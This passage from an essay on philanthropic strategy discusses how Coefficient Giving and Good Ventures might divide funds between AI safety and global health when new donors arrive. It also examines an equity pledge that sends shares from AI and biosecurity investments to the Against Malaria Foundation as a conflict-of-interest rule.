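Some of the new donors may want to choose their own causes. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* describes a private donor who works with the organization on AI safety and farm animal welfare and picks grants one at a time. Others contribute to a shared fund. In September Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a $165 million fund to help poorer countries adjust to cuts in health aid, with money from Good Ventures, the Livelihood Impact Fund and a private donor.

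If every donor decided where their own money went, the overall division would be the sum of their choices. Donors with different worldviews could also make actual agreements, without needing a veil of ignorance. But Good Ventures would still have to divide its own money, which was most of the total in 2025. Someone would also have to decide how to divide grantmakers' time, since AI donors and health donors may want to hire the same people.

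Good Ventures must also decide how to respond to other people's gifts. Suppose it has $2 billion and wants AI safety and health to receive equal amounts. New donors then give $1 billion, all to AI safety. If Good Ventures ignores them and gives $1 billion to each cause, AI safety ends up with twice as much as health. To keep the totals equal, it must cut its own AI safety grants to $500 million and give health $1.5 billion. The new donors' $1 billion would then add only $500 million to AI safety, which is not what they intended.

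Either choice can be reasonable. A funder concerned about diminishing returns should look at the total each cause receives from all donors, while one that wants other donors' trust has to let their gifts make a real difference to the causes they choose. Having many donors also provides less diversification if most made their money at the same few companies and hold similar views about AI.

### The equity pledge

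On 26 October 2026 the Against Malaria Foundation announced that it would receive any shares Coefficient Giving acquires by investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. Coefficient Giving invests in them because companies do some of the most important work on safety. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the pledge is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent. By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies they support this way.

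The pledge is a rule about conflicts of interest. It moves wealth from AI investments to malaria nets, but it is not a trade between worldviews. In a trade, the people in charge of the AI budget would get something for their own cause in return, and the two sides would have to agree on the amounts. Under the pledge, the malaria charity gives nothing up, and the amount it receives depends on what the companies turn out to be worth. A funder that cared only about AI safety could adopt the same rule, and giving the shares to almost any charity with no role in AI policy would serve the rule's purpose.

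The gift will not produce cash for some time, and nobody knows how large it will be. The rule also covers only the funder's own investments. If Anthropic's founders or employees give through Coefficient Giving, Coefficient Giving's budget will still depend partly on Anthropic's share price while its grantees try to influence Anthropic's regulation.
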